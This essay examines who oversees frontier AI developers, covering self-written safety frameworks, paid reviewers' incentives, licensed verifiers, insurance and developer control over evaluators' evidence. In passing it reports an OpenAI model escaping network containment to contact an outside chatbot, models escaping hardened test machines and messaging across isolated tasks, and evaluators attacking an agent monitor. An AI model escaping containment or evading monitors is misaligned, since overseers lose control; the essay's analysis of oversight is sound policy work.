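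Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides whether a model has reached a new level of risk by making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including test results. OpenAI then decides whether the risk left over after its precautions is acceptable. It "may" ask independent evaluators for their opinion. Its risk levels for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and it has not yet set any for harmful manipulation, so outsiders have little standard to hold it to in those areas.

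Some of OpenAI's practices are better than this suggests. It has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. If Anthropic had done the same in August, its private remark that a factor of two was plausibly behind it would have been enough to trigger the threshold. OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This resembles listing the weaknesses in one's own case, which reduced bias among the negotiators in Babcock's experiments.

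OpenAI has also reached verdicts that were inconvenient for it. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. The designation required stronger safeguards, though OpenAI still judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

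A developer's choice of which risks to cover can matter as much as the thresholds it sets. Anthropic's RSP has no separate threshold for hacking, so Anthropic could build a model like Astra without crossing a threshold for that risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but he finds the omission odd and thinks a developer has to deal with such attacks in practice. Because each company draws up its own list of risks, a company can keep all its promises without having made any about a serious danger.

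Developers also control the people who apply the criteria. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026), in the same weeks that it was deciding how those rules applied to Astra. OpenAI, which was preparing to list its shares, also reorganised the staff who assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A developer could not break up the staff of an outside reviewer it had hired, though reorganising a team doesn't necessarily weaken its work.

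The same five decisions are divided as follows at the two companies:

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Anthropic chooses the risks and thresholds | OpenAI chooses the risks and thresholds, some still provisional |
| Trigger for outside review | Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable" and the public report omits too much, or the Trust asks | OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions |
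| Reviewer | An outside expert whom Anthropic selects and the Trust approves | The internal Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if OpenAI wants them |
| Verdict | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and Trust in one case | OpenAI's leadership, with a board committee overseeing |
| Amendment | The two executives propose and the board approves after consulting the Trust | The legal department runs the process and presents major changes to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board |

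Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety policies of the same general kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies across the industry and finds that they commonly include plans for internal and external oversight, to encourage the company to carry out its policy properly. This oversight holds a company to the standard it wrote, without giving anyone outside the company a say in whether that standard was high enough.

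### Who cleared OpenAI to restart training?

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in its network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

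OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. This was its second pause in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes. In August it had suspended some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Both pauses were costly, and OpenAI made them without waiting for a regulator's order.

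OpenAI also set the condition for starting again. According to TechSpot, work would resume once the company had validated its own fixes and finished further adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the protections. OpenAI could declare that condition met by itself. It judged the new containment sufficient, and training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the escape.

The testing seems to have been serious. OpenAI moved the work into offline environments and had its strongest models try to escape them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks meant to be isolated. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the testing also uncovered a flaw in widely used software, which OpenAI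 disclosed.

Finding and fixing many holes is good evidence that the containment improved. Whether it improved enough depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable, and a developer and the public can differ widely on that. OpenAI published its detailed account on October 23, three weeks after training resumed, so outsiders who relied on that account could not assess the decision to resume beforehand.

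During the pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI describes safety cases as something it is working towards, and it was still writing the framework for them three days before it restarted. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review before each move from research to use by staff and then to public release. In response to the failed shutdown, it had also built a system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

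Safety cases would improve the evidence, but someone has to read each one and have the power to reject it. In nuclear power and aviation, a regulator usually does this. If the developer both writes and accepts the case, a sceptical reader inside the company may catch mistakes, but the developer still sets the standard for acceptance.

### What the laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the framework's thresholds. It must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but the law does not require their approval before release. The law also gave California no power to approve or refuse OpenAI's restart.

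The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's response to this law, shows how much discretion a developer has. OpenAI sets the risk levels, decides what leftover risk to accept, and determines whether a safety incident meets the legal definition that would require it to tell the authorities. Its legal department decides which updates the framework needs to remain "adequate for its purpose". The company must publish important changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so outsiders can see that it has loosened a standard but can't prevent it from doing so.

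Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework now breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of the $10 billion that the company in the earlier example stands to gain from going ahead, although the embarrassment might cost it more. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise to make a holistic judgement is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a particular test score.

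New York's RAISE Act is also a disclosure law that leaves the state to judge a developer largely by procedures the developer has chosen.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must normally let qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A signatory doesn't need external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not appoint any.

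Both exceptions are sensible in principle. Testing near-identical models repeatedly would waste the time of a few experts, and a company can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the developer is the first to decide whether an exception applies, and the similarity exception requires it to judge the same thing an external evaluator would have tested. The EU's AI Office can challenge the developer's conclusion if officials have enough information to see that something is wrong.

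Signatories have similar discretion over the reports they give to the AI Office. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It sees no need to if their capabilities haven't materially changed, if it considers a model similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicated work if the new model is released on time, but if the release is delayed, the report on the model people are using may be out of date.

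Developers can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. They must still comply with the AI Act, but they can propose their own way of showing that they do.

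## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In most of the outside reviews described so far, the developer chooses the reviewer and pays them unless they work for free. Company auditors, credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors have long worked on similar terms, and their record shows how much those terms can distort a report. Anyone a developer hired to judge whether an oversight regime was adequate would face the same incentives.

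### When leniency pays

Suppose a reviewer earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the client is worth $25 million. If the developer deserves to fail and the reviewer says so, there is a 40% chance that the developer will replace the reviewer, an average loss of $10 million. If the reviewer passes the developer instead, there is a 5% chance that a regulator will notice and fine the reviewer $50 million, an average loss of $2.5 million. Passing the developer therefore leaves the reviewer $7.5 million better off on average.

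A regulator could reverse this incentive with back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the reviewer's work without warning. If back-checks raised the chance of detection to 25%, leniency would cost the reviewer $12.5 million on average, which is more than honesty would cost. The two costs are equal when the chance of detection is 20%. Without back-checks, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter leniency, and a small reviewer couldn't pay that. The regulator could also take away the developer's power to replace the reviewer, so that the reviewer wouldn't lose money by giving a bad grade.

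| Arrangement | Average cost of an honest bad grade | Average cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the reviewer; 5% detection | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Developer chooses; back-checks raise detection to 25% | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Someone else assigns the reviewer; 5% detection | Nothing | $2.5 million |
| Developer chooses and also buys $20 million a year of other services; 25% detection | $50 million | $12.5 million |

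In the last row, a bad grade puts $25 million a year at risk instead of $5 million. Even if detection were certain, the two costs would then only be equal.

These figures treat all of the reviewer's income as profit, which exaggerates the temptation. But even if half the fee covered expenses, an honest bad grade in the first row would still cost the reviewer twice as much as leniency. The common safeguard of barring fees that depend on the grade would change none of the figures, because the reviewer already gets the same fee this year whatever it concludes, and the risk is to next year's contract.

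A developer can also get a lenient review without pressuring anyone. Suppose there are five reviewers, each with a 20% chance of being lenient by temperament. There is a 67% chance that at least one is lenient, and a developer that knows their reputations can hire that one. Lenient reviewers then win business from strict ones, even if no reviewer changes a grade to please a client.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

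The best evidence that the terms on which reviewers are hired affect their reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hire and pay themselves. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

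These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing all the samples cost up to about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits repeated 20% of the readings unannounced, usually within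 a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it, where they looked plausible. Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a false pass. A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visits, also found that average pollution at plants under the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

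Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, 15 of them in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets of terms and found that they were more accurate when the plant no longer chose and paid the firm. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from the new terms attracting more honest firms.

The trial can't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor who faced no back-checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor who faced back-checks but relied on plants for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

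The trial's result would be harder to reproduce with AI reviews than with pollution audits. Two teams can measure the same chemical at the same outlet and compare numbers, and a second team could likewise rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. But no instrument measures whether a developer's safety management is adequate, so back-checks would work better for test results than for broad verdicts. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas few organisations can competently evaluate a frontier model, and assigning reviewers at random achieves little if there are only two candidates.

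The plants' response also depended on the regulator's powers. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it used its harshest penalties on the worst polluters, so plant operators had reason to fear an accurate report. More honest reviews of AI developers might have much less effect if nobody could act on them.

### Bonds and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades, the largest agencies have charged the borrowers whose bonds they grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high grades to many complicated securities that were built from risky mortgages and later collapsed in value.

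Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of whether it matters who pays. Griffin and Tang studied one rating agency in which one team rated new securities and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

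Strobl and Xia's comparison fits the worked example closely, because the distortion seems to grow with the value of the client. It isn't a randomised trial, so companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways that affect their ratings. But comparing two ratings of the same company rules out many of the obvious alternative explanations.

The US Congress tightened the rules for company auditors after the Enron scandal. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and it required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. It also created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Brundage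 and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on this board. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so.

These reforms raise the chance of detection and reduce the other business an auditor could lose. Independent directors may also be slower than managers to dismiss a strict auditor. But the company still selects and pays its auditor. More than a decade after Enron's collapse, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

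The Act's effect on audit quality is hard to measure by comparing the years before and after it, because Congress changed several rules at once for every public company, and recent scandals had already given auditors reason to be careful. The Gujarat study had a control group, so its results deserve more weight than any such comparison.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several proposals would keep AI reviewers private but require them to hold a government licence. The licensed reviewers are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, called an early version "regulatory markets". The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued for a similar system of "private governance",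 which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, criticises private verification but explains its appeal. Legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods.

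Some states have tried to turn the idea into law. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but the bill failed. Such protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable to developers. Connecticut passed a more cautious version in 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multiyear pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.

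The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction on July 23.

The bill would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, management and precautions were adequate. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't withhold an unwelcome report from the department. A wider group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The auditor and developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit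 fee couldn't depend on the result.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. But the developers required to hire IVOs would also pay them, and only a handful of companies are large enough to need one. An IVO with two clients could lose half its income if one of them left. The bill directs the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest, which could limit a developer's freedom to dismiss its IVO, but the bill leaves the initial choice to the developer.

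The main penalty for leniency would be the loss of the licence. The department would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. For an IVO with three clients worth $25 million each, losing the licence would cost $75 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $3.75 million, well below the $10 million cost of an honest bad grade. The chance of detection would have to exceed about 13% for leniency to cost more than honesty.

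Lawsuits would add little deterrence. The bill protects licensed IVOs from liability for catastrophic losses caused by the models they assess, except where wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. If an IVO carelessly passed a model that then destroyed $2 billion of property, it would owe the victims nothing. Some protection is reasonable, since small firms might otherwise refuse the work, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent. Officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if developers legally need an IVO to operate and there are only a few.

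### What supporters of IVOs can reply

Supporters know about the incentive problem and rely on licensing to control it. Weil objects that a government able to check the verifiers' technical judgements would have little need to outsource the work.

This seems too strong. In Gujarat, rechecking a fifth of the readings was part of a package that made the rest much more reliable, and the regulator didn't have to do the rechecking itself. Supervising reviewers can take far less staff and expertise than replacing them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which could serve the same purpose. But the bill doesn't require any such checks, and an IVO that expected them to be rare would have little reason to fear being caught in a poor assessment.

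Competition among verifiers is a weaker reply. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers, but they would compete to provide what developers are paying for, which may be a quick, favourable certificate. If a public body assigned the work instead, verifiers could compete to be accurate, as Gujarat's auditors did in the trial's second year.

Supporters could accept that change without giving up private verification. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of a registry. Congress could add a levy to pay IVOs from a common pool and let the department assign them to developers, perhaps from a shortlist of those with the right expertise. Developers would still pay for verification but would no longer choose who received the money.

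### Making the reviewer pay for mistakes

Weil would make insurers the reviewers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would pay for the resulting harm, whereas a paid reviewer that made the same mistake would keep its fee. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an insured loss of $1 billion. The insurer needs an annual premium of $20 million just to cover its average losses. If it pleases the client by treating the risk as 1% and charging $10 million, it loses an average of $10 million a year.

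The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, keep monitoring the developer during the policy, and make cover conditional on fixing problems. Weil thinks the government would have a fairly simple role, setting the minimum cover and checking that insurers can pay. A developer that couldn't afford its premium might have to slow down, which Weil regards as the system working properly.

Both sides of this debate cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Supporters of IVOs note that manufacturers now pay for its tests and people still trust the mark. Weil replies that the organisation began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. Weil thinks manufacturers can pay now without ruining the tests because the people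 who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict tests.

Many potential victims of AI are not customers. If a model attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer. Weil draws a better comparison with American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car buyers have limited reason to pay for that protection, but insurers have to pay pedestrians' claims.

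Insurers may still misprice the risk for a long time. If the chance of a loss is 2% a year, there is an 82% chance of ten years without one. An insurer that underestimated the risk would seem successful during those years, and its low premiums would tend to attract developers. The insurer has more reason than a paid reviewer to correct its mistake, but it may not discover the mistake until a loss occurs.

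Weil argues that insurers can price AI risk with little data, as they have for other new technologies. They covered satellites before they had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Insurers can charge more where the evidence is thin, which would reward developers for being easier to evaluate. But private cover for nuclear reactors had limits. The 1957 US law that supported it capped the industry's liability and put government money behind the private pools.

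Weil concedes that the largest disasters are a harder problem, and that for these risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm and an insurer has promised to pay up to $5 billion. The average harm is $10 billion, but the insurer's average payment is only $50 million, so the premium would reflect only 0.5% of that harm. The policy limit would cap the insurer's losses, much as bankruptcy caps the developer's.

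Weil suggests several partial remedies. The law could require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages if any of them caused a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. Courts could award large damages after near misses. Weil also argues that measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, would reduce catastrophic risk too. This is plausible for those measures, but a developer could satisfy its insurer on everyday hacking losses and still be unprepared for a model that deliberately hides what it can do.

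Mandatory insurance therefore looks promising for harms that a company can pay for. It is much less useful for judging whether oversight is adequate for the catastrophes that concern frontier developers most, and Weil would keep public oversight for those.

### How AI evaluators get their money now

No law yet provides a common pool of money to pay reviewers, and the evaluators working with developers have very different sources of income. METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR had no fee to lose when it told Anthropic that the company's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they hadn't.

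Developers still have some influence over METR. It uses large amounts of free computing credit from them and needs their permission to study their models closely. A developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also said that it must compete with frontier developers for staff, because the people it needs to judge their safety arguments might otherwise work for them. Some of those people may want a job at a developer later, and refusing donations doesn't remove that incentive.

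The consulting firm Accenture has a more conventional arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's staff would work inside Anthropic, testing its models and safeguards with access close to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources once they exist.

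Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, but it also does a lot of other business with Accenture. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the firms would form a joint business group. A harsh evaluation could therefore put this other business at risk as well as the evaluation contract, as in the last row of the table.

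On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their letter calls for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business. Fathom's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, so at least one prominent supporter of IVOs wants stricter independence than a ban on payment that depends on findings.

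Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, adopts a test that Accenture could pass more easily: evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion, the yearly payment would be about 0.3% of its revenue.

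Enron was also a small client for Arthur Andersen, providing less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. But the partners and the office that served Enron had much more to lose than the firm as a whole. Whether Accenture's evaluators are independent will depend partly on who decides their pay and promotions, and on whether those people also want to sell more Claude projects.

Anthropic has now given METR employee-like access too, and works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Because these evaluators have different sources of income, it may be possible to test whether payment affects their conclusions, much as Strobl and Xia did with credit ratings. If Accenture regularly reached more favourable conclusions than METR from the same evidence, outsiders would have reason to suspect that payment was influencing the results. They could make that comparison only if both evaluators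 examined the same questions and published enough of their reasoning to show where they disagreed.

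## Who controls the evidence

METR takes no money from AI companies, but for the assessment it published in November 2026, it still needed Anthropic to open its records, make researchers available and let it publish non-public information. Any outside reviewer of a frontier developer needs the same cooperation, because the models, the logs and the people who understand them are inside the company.

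### How evidence drops out of a review

When a developer and a reviewer agree on the scope of a review, the developer can keep a question out, and outsiders will rarely learn that anybody proposed it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it, and they can't tell whether the answer would have embarrassed Anthropic.

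Once the scope is settled, the developer can still refuse to provide a document or offer a summary instead. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, although Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected. A reviewer can tell the public about a refusal, but not about a document it doesn't know exists. This is probably the best argument for embedding evaluators, since people who use a company's internal systems may come across such documents.

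During testing, the developer controls which version of the model the reviewer gets, and for how long. A careful report states both so that readers can take them into account. But access often ends with the test. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this. Even a willing developer can't always let others repeat a test. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that exact replication may be infeasible where a test relies on company secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't share securely.

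Developers usually see a draft of an external review, which lets them correct mistakes but also argue for gentler wording. Outsiders normally see only the final text. METR handled this problem well when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published its original review next to an updated one and recommended that people read the original. The original also shows that a reviewer can depend on a developer for access and still criticize it bluntly. In it, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

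The developer may then redact the report. Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but they may not be able to tell when the reviewer has reworded a sentence to avoid revealing a secret. The reviewer can best describe what was removed or changed if it has both versions of a document. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

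Finally, a contract may let the developer stop publication altogether. METR used to accept terms that required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. If a company refuses, outsiders may never learn that the review took place.

### METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators on October 15, nine weeks after METR began its assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report.

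The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

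Readers can check some of the evidence. METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The published numbers are therefore compatible with either a dramatic acceleration or very little. METR also relied on redacted evidence, which included most of what it found most informative.

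METR's approach to transparency, published on October 14, allows it to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR put a summary of the redactions at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the withheld information.

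Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a piece of evidence is alarming. The developer redacts all alarming evidence, and also redacts half of all reassuring evidence for genuine commercial reasons. It will then redact 65% of the evidence (30% + 35%), and a redacted item will have a 46% chance of being alarming (30/65). Readers should be more suspicious than before, but they still can't tell why a given item was redacted. If the reviewer could not mention redactions, readers would see only reassuring evidence and might not realise that anything was missing. Readers learn much more if the reviewer has read the redacted passage and is allowed to say how it affected the conclusion.

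It seems unlikely that Anthropic was trying to hide bad news in this case, because it let METR publish an alarming conclusion and broadly agreed with it. But the redactions prevent anyone else from finding METR's mistakes. METR's team was not unanimous, and other experts might have found such ambiguous evidence more or less alarming than METR did.

The details of bottlenecks in AI development matter especially for judging oversight. A regime that needs three months to review a model may be adequate at the present pace of development but far too slow at four times that pace. Whether the pace will keep rising depends on which bottlenecks, if any, are likely to limit it, and outsiders can't see the evidence on that.

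METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It criticised the redactions, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by making this criticism, a risk that might have kept another evaluator quiet.

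### Other reviewers, other terms

Half a year earlier, METR had tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. The report concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them very hard to shut down. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could use in the public one. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a courtesy and without asking for approval.

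The companies made a real concession by giving up the right to approve the report. However, any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left, and readers could not have known. This option probably helped persuade nervous companies to take part, but a company is most likely to use it when the public most needs the report.

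METR acknowledges that it objected only to redactions that seemed fairly important, because it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Each of these choices may have been reasonable, but they all favoured the companies, and no contract required them.

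OpenAI has so far offered evaluators narrower access than its chief executive promised. Sam Altman pledged on September 12, 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that offer access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't fulfil the pledge. METR, for example, may set its own priorities when it looks for misaligned behaviour, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work look more like consulting than oversight.

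Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under its published terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is better than an unrestricted right to redact, but it may be difficult to enforce because most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model are also confidential, and OpenAI could honestly give confidentiality as its reason.

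Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip, and a company takes a risk if it formally confirms a false statement. But if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or other proof to publish the claim. Apollo can at least tell the public that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

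| Review | What the company can keep out | What the reviewer can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's review of four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information, or all of it by leaving | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant, but not silent exits |
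| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable, and unconfirmed remarks by staff | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |

Government testers also appear to depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. In UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a parliamentary answer of December 3, a British minister said that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release. The minister described strong relationships with developers and did not mention any legal power to demand a model. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

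Governments don't need a developer's money, and they have classified knowledge about weapons that a company may lack. But a government that wants to keep receiving models has a relationship with the developer to protect, as METR does. Testing a finished model before release would also have missed most of what METR studied at Anthropic, which came from the company's training records and its researchers.

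### What secrecy protects

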